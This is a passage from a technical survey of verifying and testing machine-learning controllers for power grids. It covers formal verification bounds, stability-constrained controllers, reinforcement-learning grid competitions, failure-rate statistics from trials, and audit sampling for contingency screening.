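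The cases in these tests are also easier than some that control-room operators would face. Most of the grids come from a public collection described in *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2019), which was meant to provide a common standard after contributors found limitations in older test data. Liu and colleagues, like Zhang, Yu and colleagues, kept only cases for which a permitted dispatch existed. If demand in the example rose to 210 megawatts, the two generators could not meet it, and there would be no permitted dispatch to project onto. Someone would have to decide in advance which limit to relax or which customers to disconnect.

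### Controllers that are stable by design

When a controller responds to measurements, each action changes the next measurement. A badly designed controller can therefore cause growing oscillations even if every action stays within its limits. To prevent this, some designers restrict the form of the neural network so that the grid must settle.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, do this for inverters that regulate voltage with reactive power. At each step an inverter moves part of the way to the value its network requests:

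new q = q + ε × (φ(v) − q)

Here q is reactive power, v is the measured voltage, φ is the trained network and ε is the step size. The grid settles if two conditions hold. The network must never request more reactive power when voltage rises, and for a single inverter the step size must satisfy

ε < 2 ÷ (1 + L²X²), and ε < 1

where L is the steepest slope of φ and X is how strongly reactive power changes the voltage. With L at 4 and X at 0.5, ε must be below 0.4. To see why the step size matters, suppose the network's response is a straight line with that slope. At ε = 1, any deviation reverses sign and doubles at every step. At ε = 0.3 it shrinks to a tenth of its size each time.

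Yuan and colleagues use a type of network whose structure enforces the first condition whatever weights training produces. Inverters that share measurements only have to meet the condition jointly. In older designs, each inverter measures only its own voltage and must meet the condition separately. Engineers can test such a controller in some of the ways they test a relay. If they test it at two voltages, its output at any voltage between them must lie between the two results.

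The proof assumes a linear model of the grid. For the grid's actual nonlinear equations, it guarantees only that the grid settles after a small enough disturbance, and Yuan and colleagues leave determining how small to future work. A severe fault could be too large for the guarantee to apply.

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, use a different kind of proof for wind turbines that help to hold frequency on a small grid. Their network imitates an optimiser that was told the size of each disturbance. Training must also find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy:

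V(x) = xᵀPx

The vector x contains the deviations from normal, and P is a matrix that makes V positive unless every deviation is zero. If V falls at every step, the deviations die out. The proof uses known bounds on how each unit in the network can respond, so it does not require testing inputs one at a time.

This proof covers a model with four variables, including generator speed and turbine speed. It shows that the deviations die out, but not that frequency stays within its limits while they do. Kamal and colleagues check that in a detailed simulation of a 33-node grid, and report that frequency stays close to the limits even with several turbines. By contrast, *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained without any stability guarantee. In simulated line faults on a simplified British grid,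 it reduced frequency fluctuations by 53 per cent on average but made one mild case slightly worse.

### When the equations are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can satisfy equations that describe the grid incorrectly. If a fault has reduced A's capacity to 90 megawatts but the database still lists 100, projection will return 100 and 50 and report no violation. The simulation models of the South Australian wind farms had the same kind of defect, because they left out the limit on repeated voltage dips.

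Supporters of learned models reply that conventional software has this weakness too. A conventional solver with the wrong capacity for A would also return 100 and 50. Chen and colleagues note that real-time markets use the linear form, whose solutions can never satisfy the AC equations. If the lines in the example lost 3 megawatts, a dispatch of 100 and 50 would leave the grid 3 megawatts short, and governors and automatic generation control would make up the difference. Conventional AC solvers can also miss the cheapest dispatch. On Afrin and Ardakanian's 14-bus grid, a single run of the solver gave dispatches that cost on average 13 per cent more than the best of five runs.

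The reply works for errors that both programs share, but a conventional solver is easier to correct. Once an operator enters A's real capacity, the solver's next solution will stay within it. A network trained with the old limit will keep using it until someone retrains the network, unless a later step applies the new limit. Projection is such a step, which is why it held up in the congested test when penalties did not.

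The most reliable designs put most of the physics in ordinary code around the network. The projection's limits pass the test for "derived from physics", although the network's weights still do not. That may be acceptable for dispatch, because with those limits enforced a bad proposal mainly costs money.

Projection cannot help a protective relay in this way, because whether the relay may trip depends on whether there is a fault, which the network itself has to determine.

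## Mathematical proof about a trained model's behaviour

If no surrounding code can correct a neural network's output, engineers have to know beforehand what the network will do. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas a test checks only one input. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than the studies behind most older controls. But so far, the proofs for grid models are tight only for small grids, narrow input ranges or simple properties.

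### From an input range to a verdict

A network with one input and two units is enough to show the method:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose x measures how far frequency has fallen, on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is the network's target for a battery's output, as a fraction of the battery's rating.

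The engineer chooses an input range, here x from 0 to 1, and then states a property, such as "y never exceeds 0.6". A program called a verifier translates the network into a form it can analyse for the whole range at once. The verifier then proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time without determining whether the property holds.

The fastest translation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. The first unit lies between 0 and 1. In the second, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first puts y between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. Since 1 is above 0.6, the verifier can't prove the property, but it hasn't found a counterexample either.

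The property is true. When x is below 0.5, the second unit is zero and y = x. When x is above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5. The interval bounds are too wide because they treat the two units as if they had separate inputs. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

An exact method avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. One way is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be whole numbers. Let r be the output of the second unit, and let b be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints are

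r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x − 0.5

r ≤ 0.5b and r ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − b)

The constraints force r to be 0 when b = 0 and x − 0.5 when b = 1. The solver finds that the largest possible value of y = x − r is 0.5, which proves the property. Each additional unit that could be on or off within the range needs its own b and can double the number of cases. Solvers can rule out many cases without examining them, but solving time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

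Linear bounds are a compromise between the two methods. They enclose each unit's output between two straight lines, so the bounds still depend on x. The second unit's output is never above 0.5x, and never below a(x − 0.5) for any slope a from 0 to 1. So y is at least 0.5x, which is never negative, and at most x − a(x − 0.5). With a = 0 the upper bound is still 1, but with a = 1 it falls to 0.5, the true maximum.

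*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of verifiers built on this idea. The basic version, CROWN, chooses the slopes by a fixed rule. More advanced versions search for better slopes and, if the bounds are still too loose, split the problem into cases. The bounds loosen with each layer, so a verifier often has to split the problem many times for a large network.

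These verifiers answer yes-or-no questions. To find the worst-case violation, Giraud and colleagues ask whether the violation always stays below some value, and use each answer to halve the range in which the worst case could lie. If the verifier runs out of time, they keep the lowest upper bound it has proved. The real worst case cannot exceed this bound but may be far below it.

### How much verifiers have proved for dispatch

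These proofs have mainly been about optimisation proxies, the networks that predict a dispatch. A grid has many limits, and *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) shows how to check them together. It adds layers to the network to compute the largest of all the possible violations, so one run of the verifier finds the worst. For two violations u and v, the larger is v + ReLU(u − v), which the verifier can treat as one more unit in the network.

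*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) presents a method intended to extend worst-case analysis to large grids. Klamkin and colleagues report that it uses a specialised network verifier to speed up the search for bad cases in the linear form of optimal power flow. They list it among three studies in which a proxy's worst case was often orders of magnitude worse than its average.

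In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, one of the other two, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) look for the most that a proxy's dispatch can cost above the cheapest one. Their proxies already meet demand and respect generator limits, but line overloads add a penalty to the cost. In their tests, all loads move up or down together by a stated percentage, and each load can also vary separately by 5 per cent. The table gives the solver's times with their faster formulation.

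| Buses | Common change in load | Time to find the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Up to ±20% | About 1 second or less |
| 118 | ±20% | 59 seconds |
| 300 | ±2% | 7 minutes |
| 300 | ±5% | 2.9 hours |
| 300 | ±10% and ±20% | Unsolved after 6 hours |
| 1,354 | None to ±20% | Unsolved after 6 hours |

An unsolved case can leave a wide range of possible answers. For 1,354 buses and a change of ±20 per cent, the worst dispatch the researchers found cost about $0.58 million more than the optimum, but the solver could prove only that no dispatch cost over $236 million more than the optimum. The true worst case could be anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 400.

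The 300-bus results also show that a long search can miss a bad case. When loads could vary by up to 5 per cent, the solver proved that the worst gap was about $651,000. A range of ±10 per cent includes all of those cases, so its worst gap must be at least as large. Yet after six hours of searching the wider range, the solver had found no gap larger than $597,000.

### Proofs for the AC equations

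Giraud and colleagues work with the harder AC form, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their neural networks have three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units, and the demand at each load can range from 60 to 100 per cent of its nominal value. They compare two designs.

The first design uses completion, in which the network predicts the generators' settings and a power-flow solver calculates the rest. The table shows how far these networks could exceed the generators' power limits, in units of the grid's base power, which is typically 100 megawatts on such test grids.

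| Buses | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proved ceiling, ordinary training | Proved ceiling, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

For the last column, the network was trained with a penalty on its ceiling, which CROWN calculated during training. The penalty had little effect on dispatch cost, and it lowered the proved ceilings by about 45 per cent on two grids and by more than 80 per cent on the others.

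No test produced a measurable violation, but on the 300-bus grid the proof can't rule out one of about 1,650 megawatts. The tests may have missed rare inputs that cause large violations, or the proved ceiling on violations may be much too high. Giraud and colleagues emphasise that sampling misses worst cases, but they also attribute many of the high ceilings to loose bounds and to time limits of 100 or 300 seconds. Without a counterexample, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes. The ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the network is dangerous, and it is far too high to show that the network is safe.

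The verifier also can't handle the power-flow solver, which repeats a calculation until it converges, so Giraud and colleagues could prove nothing about line flows or about voltages away from the generators for this design. Their second network predicts the voltage at every bus. Fixed formulas, which verifiers can handle, then give the flows and the generation. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the line flows computed from the predicted voltages never exceed their limits. On the 793-bus grid, training with bounds cut the ceiling on voltage violations from a physically absurd 53 times normal voltage to 0.35 times. Giraud and colleagues accept that even 0.35 may be too high for widespread use.

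However, the demand implied by the predicted voltages does not exactly match the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, it was wrong at individual loads by an average of about 15 per cent for active power and 28 per cent for reactive power. The proof therefore covers flows that would differ from those on a real grid serving the actual demand. The first design doesn't have this problem, because its solver balances the grid exactly, but that solver also prevents the verifier from checking most of the grid.

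### Searching for bad cases

Finding a bad case is much easier than proving that none exists. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tried a search that starts from many points and repeatedly adjusts the loads in the direction that increases the cost gap. On the 300-bus grid with a ±1 per cent change, it came within 0.4 per cent of the true worst case in 7 seconds, while the exact solver took 166. With a ±5 per cent change it fell 12 per cent short, and its output would not have shown the shortfall.

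*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies a search of this kind to a neural network that chooses which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. Choosing the lines conventionally takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. The search looks for the combination of loads and fire risks that leads the neural network to cut off the most customers, assuming that operators then re-dispatch the generators as well as they can. For the largest neural network, with 9.6 million parameters, the search took about 31 seconds. The case it found disconnected 42 per cent more load than the worst of 100 random samples.

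The search also found a combination that an engineer might not have thought to test. On a 14-bus grid, it mostly raised active demand and lowered reactive demand, although load shedding usually goes with high reactive demand. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive demand led the network to switch off more lines. Cases like this are useful for testing and retraining, but the search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A safety proof needs an upper bound, because an even worse case may exist.

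### Certifying each answer in use

Klamkin and colleagues argue that using worst-case proofs to decide whether to adopt a proxy takes a lot of computation and leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions". Their program instead uses duality, a property of linear optimisation, to check every dispatch as the network produces it.

Duality makes it possible to calculate a minimum cost without finding the cheapest dispatch. Take the earlier example of two generators that can each produce 100 megawatts, A at $20 per megawatt-hour and B at $30, with demand of 150 megawatts. Suppose both receive a price of λ dollars per megawatt-hour. The total payment of 150λ equals their costs plus their profits. A's profit can't exceed 100 × (λ − 20) and B's can't exceed 100 × (λ − 30), or zero if the price is below the generator's cost. So any dispatch that meets demand must cost at least

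150λ − 100 × max(0, λ − 20) − 100 × max(0, λ − 30)

This holds for every value of λ, so a second neural network can supply an estimate. If it outputs 29.8, the minimum is 4,470 − 980 = $3,490 an hour. If the first network outputs a dispatch of 98 megawatts from A and 52 from B, at $3,520, that dispatch costs at most $30, or 0.9 per cent, more than the optimum. The program calculates this limit without using the optimum itself, which is $3,500.

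If the second network outputs a price of 29, the minimum falls to $3,450 and the gap grows to $70, slightly over 2 per cent. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, the program would reject the same dispatch and call a conventional solver, even though it costs only 0.6 per cent more than the optimum. A bad price can cause an unnecessary solver run, but it can't make an expensive dispatch pass the check.

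On a real grid, the second network also predicts a price for each line. The table shows how much faster the combined program was than the conventional solver on a batch of 240,000 cases, including the time for cases that went to the solver. Klamkin and colleagues trained the networks both with standard training, which reduces every gap, and with a method that reduces only gaps above 1 per cent.

| Buses | Training | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
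|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | Standard | 168 times | 589 times | 1,646 times |
| 1,354 | Aimed at 1% | 2 times | 1,783 times | 2,164 times |
| 2,869 | Standard | 109 times | 333 times | 1,673 times |
| 2,869 | Aimed at 1% | 50 times | 388 times | 1,799 times |
| 9,241 | Standard | 82 times | 707 times | 959 times |
| 9,241 | Aimed at 1% | 64 times | 925 times | 1,113 times |

On the largest grid, the networks alone took 0.64 seconds and the solver took 711 seconds, about 1,110 times as long. The speed-up at a tolerance of 2 per cent is almost the same, so hardly any cases can have gone to the solver. At the other extreme, a speed-up of 2 means the solver was still doing about half of its original work.

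These are averages over a large batch. In live dispatch, the schedule has to leave time for the solver in every case, because any of them might need it. The solver would probably also be needed most often in unusual conditions, when the networks are least accurate.

Unlike a proof made in advance, the certificate needs no stated input range and remains valid after retraining, because the program checks the answer rather than the network. But it certifies only cost, so line overloads remain possible. It also requires the problem to be convex, as linear problems are, meaning that any mixture of two permitted dispatches is also permitted. The AC form is not convex, so the calculated minimum may stay well below the true optimum however good the prices are.

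A controller that reacts to measurements has no cost gap to calculate, but it can also have a run-time check with a fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement called Simplex, in which a monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour. This works only if the simpler controller can still recover from the situation it inherits. It could correct a battery's output a moment later, but if a learned relay had already opened a breaker, it couldn't undo that.

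### The property, the range and the grid model

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A network whose output is always zero also satisfies "y never exceeds 0.6", but a battery under its control would never help to restore frequency. The engineer would also have to prove a second property, for example that y is at least 0.4 whenever x is above 0.5. Zheng and colleagues say more generally that verified properties provide practical assurance only when someone has connected them to the requirements of the whole system.

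For a relay, the property to prove would be that it trips for every fault on its line and for nothing else. Engineers would need to describe mathematically all the current and voltage waveforms that faults can produce, and all the harmless disturbances that resemble them. A lower and an upper limit for each measurement isn't enough to describe these. Proof is therefore hardest to apply to protection, where a wrong action has the most immediate effect.

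The input range covered by a proof can also be too narrow or too wide. Giraud and colleagues' proofs do not apply if any load falls below 60 per cent of its nominal value, as some might on a holiday night. Ordinary code can easily handle this by checking the inputs and switching to a conventional method when one is out of range. A range that is too wide is harder to fix. Loads usually rise and fall together, and Giraud and colleagues' training cases reflect this, but their proofs also cover cases in which one load is at 60 per cent and its neighbour at 100. The worst case may therefore be a combination that never occurs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the range to cases in which loads move mainly together.

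The proofs also assume a particular grid model. In these studies of optimal power flow, the loads vary but the lines stay the same. When a line goes out of service, power takes different routes, and a proof about line flows no longer applies. To cover a 200-line grid both intact and with any one line out, as N-1 requires, engineers would need 201 proofs, or one proof over a much larger set of conditions. An error in the grid data would affect every proof, as it does with projection.

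Verifiers are complicated programs and may have bugs. Some, such as Marabou, can output a proof for a separate program to check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker, which relies on the Farkas lemma. By this lemma, when a set of linear inequalities has no solution, they can always be scaled and added to give an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. Once the verifier has found the right multipliers, the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

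### After retraining or a change to the grid

If retraining changed the 0.5 in the small network to 0.7, the network's highest output would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and exceed the limit of 0.6. The old proof would no longer apply, because it covered only the network's old numbers. A verifier must therefore analyse the network again after every retraining, even if the change to the weights looks small.

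Engineers face a similar task with a remedial action scheme. It may need new studies when the grid around it changes, and it needs a new review, which can take four months, when its logic changes. A learned model would need new proofs in both situations, because either a change to the grid or retraining alone can invalidate a proof about line flows.

Repeating a proof could take much less work than repeating a review. The properties are already written, and proving them takes a computer about a minute for a grid the size of Chen, Zhao and colleagues' 118-bus case. A reliability coordinator could approve the properties and the input range once, then allow each retrained version to run if the same properties are proved for it. This would resemble the present rule that lets owners change an arming threshold without a new review. On a large grid, however, the verifier may not finish, and the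 owner would then have to keep the old version in service or fall back on a conventional method.

A review of a remedial action scheme also covers questions that repeating a proof would not, such as whether the scheme could interact badly with neighbouring schemes. Before the 2011 blackout around San Diego, engineers could have proved that each automatic scheme met its own specification, and the lines would still have opened. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving specifications version numbers and revising them as the model, its training data and its operating conditions change. On a power grid, that would mean reconsidering the specified properties whenever a neighbouring utility adds or changes a scheme.

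## Simulation experiments and how much testing can show

When no proof covers a learned model's behaviour, the evidence has to come from trials. Many grid controllers also learn by trial, through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that such a program can't practise on a physical grid, so the trials take place in simulation.

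### Learning to run a simulated grid

RTE, the French system operator, set up a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The 2019 competition used a grid with only 20 lines and 5 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the much harder 2020 competition, which drew more than 300 participants.

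Each program ran a grid for a simulated week in five-minute steps. It could switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations, which costs almost nothing, or change the generators' output, which is expensive. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, and the run ended as soon as any customer lost supply. On one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the other, the share of renewable energy varied, and the test weeks used energy mixes that the programs had not been trained on.

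A program scored 0 if it lasted as long as one that did nothing and 80 if it finished the week, plus up to 20 points for cutting costs. A team from the technology company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59.3 and 51.1 over 24 test weeks. The organisers' rule-based program scored about 25 on the opponent track.

Machine learning accounts for only part of the programs' success. The runner-up on the renewables track scored 49.3 without a learned model, by simulating actions from an ordered list of 200 and choosing among them. The ten leading programs on each track, including Baidu's, also simulated their proposed actions before taking one, so none relied on a network's output alone.

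The opponent track had nine weeks that no program finished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was high. On the renewables track, the seven unfinished weeks had 27 or 32 per cent renewable energy. The training mixes ranged from 10 to 30 per cent, so the failures at 32 per cent involved distribution shift, but those at 27 per cent were inside the training range. Some of the weeks may also have been impossible to finish, but nobody can tell, because the problem is too large to calculate the best response. Marot and colleagues expected the technology to lead to assistants for operators, not to a fully autonomous system.

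Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built *RL2Grid*, a standard benchmark on the same simulator, and extended the task to a month. They measured the average share of the month that the grid survived. The table gives the best result among the learning algorithms they tried when the switching programs had 50 actions to choose from.

| Grid | Switching, learning alone | Switching, with operators' rules | Changing generation, learning alone |
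|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 36 buses, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 118 buses, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The rules come from control-room practice. Under one, the program does nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. Under another, it restores the grid's normal layout once the danger has passed. The rules helped on every grid, but a survival rate of 0.28 still means the grid collapses after about eight days on average.

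Marchesini and colleagues also trained a program with explicit penalties for breaking safety limits. On the 14-bus grid, it kept the grid running for less time than the unpenalised versions and overloaded lines more severely. The researchers suspect the penalties made the learning problem too hard for the algorithm.

These results don't show the best that learned controllers can do. The algorithms were general-purpose, had 48 hours of computing time and, unlike the competition winners, did not simulate each action before taking it. But the benchmark is easier than real operation in some ways. Its demand and generation data are synthetic, and its outages are random, whereas an N-1 check covers the loss of any single component. Real transmission grids are also larger, with hundreds or thousands of buses.

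### A learned controller with two safety checks

A more recent experiment, Shamseldein's *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), replaces part of automatic generation control, which corrects frequency and power exchanges between areas. The replacement is a decision transformer, a neural network related to those behind language models. It predicts the next change in each generator's output from the last 3.2 seconds of measurements and a target reward. It learned from 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller's operation, with random noise added to that controller's actions.

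The test grid is a 140-bus model of north-eastern North America with 48 generators. Shamseldein cut the inertia of the 14 largest to a tenth, to imitate their replacement by wind turbines. Every proposed action then had to pass two checks:

1. A linear calculation predicts the flow on each line and compares it with the line's emergency rating.
2. A simplified model that treats all the generators as one machine simulates the next second. It rejects the action if frequency would fall below 59.4 hertz or change by more than 0.5 hertz per second.

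If an action failed either check, the conventional controller acted instead. This happened in 0.78 per cent of steps over 22 runs of 40 seconds each.

In the main result, the learned controller cut accumulated area control error by more than 99 per cent. Shamseldein concedes that this figure may be misleading, because the conventional controller's error was already close to zero, at 0.26 megawatt-seconds. The lowest frequency was the same under both controllers, and the learned one's dispatch cost about 2 per cent more. The simulator forces generation to match demand at every step, which holds frequency near 60 hertz whatever the controller does. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the fallback would keep a real grid's frequency safe.

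The results changed sharply when the grid's inertia did:

| Cut in the grid's inertia | Steps in which the conventional controller took over |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 15% | 99.9% |
| 30%, the main test case | 1.6% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

The learned controller was almost useless on the original grid, although a grid with more inertia is normally easier to control. The first two cases, with inertia of about 5.2 and 4.1 seconds, were both within the stated training range of 3 to 8 seconds. According to Shamseldein, the network had adapted to the particular grid with 30 per cent less inertia. A run-time test that checked only whether inertia was inside the training range would have let the controller act. The checks on each action caught the problem, so they were more useful here than a check on the inputs would have been.

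Both checks, however, use a model with only one machine, which can't represent generators in one region swinging against those in another. In a separate linear analysis, the conventional controller more than doubled the damping of the main swing of this kind, while the learned controller added no damping. The learned controller's actions could therefore pass both checks and still leave the grid less stable than the conventional controller would.

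There is even less evidence about equipment failures. Shamseldein simulated the loss of 20 generators without trouble, but in 19 of 20 line outages the power-flow calculation found no solution, so only one line outage produced any evidence about the controller. He attributes the failed calculations to the solver and the test grid.

### The arithmetic of trials without failures

Suppose a program fails in a fraction p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

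(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the second figure rises to about 47,000. If a program had finished all 24 weeks in the 2020 competition, its failure rate could still have been as high as 12 per cent a week.

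Faults on real lines are much too rare to supply 30,000 cases. All of China's lines above 220 kilovolts together have about 2,000 faults a year, so collecting that many would take 15 years. On a single 100-kilometre line, it would take about 93,000 years.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the program makes decisions. A program that dispatches generators every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so it could fail about ten times a year and still meet the bound. For a relay, the misoperation rate of existing equipment can't serve as the target because it leaves out the disturbances in which relays correctly didn't operate.

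### Why simulated trials count for less

A computer can run 30,000 simulations in a day or two, but simulations usually violate two assumptions of the 3/n rule, that each trial is independent and that it comes from the conditions the program will face.

Shamseldein's 22 runs contain 8,800 control steps. If every step were an independent trial and none had failed, the upper bound would be about 1 in 2,900. But one step is very much like the next, a tenth of a second later. If each run counts as one trial, the bound is about 13 per cent. For runs of m steps whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, statisticians use an approximation:

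effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 400 steps per run and a correlation of only 0.1 between steps in the same run, the 8,800 steps provide about as much information as 215 independent trials, and the bound is about 1.4 per cent.

Separate runs also share any errors in their simulator. AEMO's models of the South Australian wind farms left out the limit on repeated voltage dips, so every simulation that used them would have left it out too. Running more simulations narrows the uncertainty about the machine-learning model but doesn't correct this kind of error.

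Representativeness can matter even more. Suppose a program passes 30,000 independent simulated trials, but 1 per cent of real conditions never occur in the simulator, and the program fails in half of those. Its real failure rate is then at least

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 1 in 200, which is 50 times the bound. The arithmetic was correct, but it applied to the simulator's mixture of conditions. Engineers can improve matters by testing rare conditions separately, such as winter peaks with a line already out of service. Each such group then needs its own 30,000 trials to reach the same bound.

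A controller can also change the mixture of grid conditions it faces. One that always picks the cheapest dispatch will load some lines more heavily than human operators did, so records from before its installation no longer match the conditions it operates in.

### Auditing a random sample on the live grid

Sampling from current conditions avoids much of this difficulty. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies the idea to the N-1 check, in which operators test whether losing any one line would overload another. A full AC power-flow calculation covers only one outage at a time, so operators often use a faster linear estimate to decide which outages to skip. That estimate can be wrong when the grid is under stress.

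Manoharan's method works as follows each time a controller proposes a new operating point:

1. The linear estimate gives every possible outage a danger score.
2. The program draws a random sample of outages, ignoring their scores, and runs the full calculation on each. This sample is the audit.
3. It starts with a strict cut-off score and loosens it step by step. At each step it uses the audit to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of outages below the cut-off that would overload a line. It stops before that limit exceeds a chosen budget.
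4. It runs the full calculation on every outage above the final cut-off, and skips the rest apart from those already in the audit.

Step 3 uses the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If the budget is 15 per cent and the required confidence is 90 per cent, an audit that finds no overloads must include at least 15 outages from below the cut-off (ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.85, rounded up). With a budget of 5 per cent, it must include at least 45. The sample is random and comes from the operating point in question, so the guarantee holds however far the controller has moved the grid from past conditions. If the linear estimate becomes unreliable, the audit finds more overloads and the program checks more outages in full.

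The method limits the share of outages below the cut-off that would cause an overload, but it does not guarantee that each one is safe. If 200 outages fall below the cut-off, a budget of 15 per cent permits up to 30 that would overload a line, whereas N-1 permits none. Manoharan acknowledges this and presents the method as a way to decide what to check first, not as a replacement where rules require every outage to be checked. The method covers only overloads, not voltage problems.

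In the hardest comparison, on a 1,354-bus grid under stress, the budget was 15 per cent:

| Method | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Outages checked in full |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cut-off set from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Worst-scoring outages, same number as the audit method | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

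The safety margin did not help because the linear estimate rated many dangerous outages as comfortably safe. Checking the worst-scoring outages happened to work, but it gave no way of knowing how many to check. The amount of work saved is less certain than the safety result, because Manoharan reports it as 47 per cent in this comparison and 23 per cent elsewhere for the same grid, method and budget.

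Another test, on a 300-bus grid, replaced a controller that shared generation proportionally with one that minimised cost without considering outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30 to 61 per cent. A cut-off set under the old controller then let through 16.6 per cent, slightly over the budget. The audit reduced this to 4.3 per cent but required full checks of 84 per cent of the outages. The test has not been run with a trained network, but the method should work with one because it needs only the operating point.

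On a grid of that size, the saving may not be worth the risk. Checking all 268 credible outages takes about 3 seconds, and the audit method cuts this to 0.8 seconds. A system that dispatches every five minutes could check them all. The method is more attractive on a grid with thousands of lines, or for a controller that compares many possible actions.

The audit also depends on a trusted calculation that can determine the correct answer in each case. AC power flow does this for line overloads if the grid data are correct, but there is no equivalent calculation for a relay.

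### High scores in protection studies

Evidence about learned relays comes mainly from tests before installation, and studies often report near-perfect scores. Oelhaf and colleagues argue that these scores can't be compared. A model that scores 99 per cent on a simple line with no branches or loops may have had a much easier task than one that scores 90 per cent on a more complex grid. Studies also differ in which measurements the model receives, how long it may wait before deciding and what counts as a correct answer.

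A type test fixes all of this in advance, so a third party can repeat it. Published research on learned protection is far from that standard. In the team's earlier review of 119 studies, 82.5 per cent gave no access to their data, only 1.7 per cent released code or models, and about half did not state how often they sampled the current and voltage. Even many such studies together can't replace a type test, because each tests a different thing and hardly anyone can repeat them.

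Oelhaf and colleagues propose that every study specify seven things before reporting a score:

- the protection task
- the grid and equipment it covers
- the available measurements
- the time allowed for a decision
- the correct answers and which cases count
- the division of data between training and testing
- the results to report, including how and where the model fails

They demonstrate this on 9,022 simulated cases from one 90-kilovolt double line. A small neural network identified the type of fault with a score of 0.991 out of 1, using 20 milliseconds of data. The same kind of network located faults with an average error of 10.2 per cent of the line's length. For comparison, the fastest zone of a distance relay usually leaves a margin of only 20 per cent at the far end. With fewer measurements, the location error roughly doubled, while the classification score hardly changed. A conventional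 method located faults more accurately than the networks, but it had more information because it used synchronised measurements from both ends.

The 0.991 also measures less than it seems to, because the simulation supplied the moment each fault began and the test used data from just after it. The network never had to decide whether a fault had occurred, or to ignore a motor starting or a line being switched on. That decision is most of a relay's job, and a single headline score would not have shown that the test left it out.

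The framework would let engineers see which conditions a study has left out and then choose further tests to fill the gaps. It is not a certification procedure and is not presented as one. A certificate would also need agreed test cases, pass marks and an independent tester.

### RAND's simulations of many AI users

All these experiments test one learned program at a time. A popular account from the US research organisation RAND describes thousands of simulations of "a working power grid" in which performance slipped as more operators gained AI.

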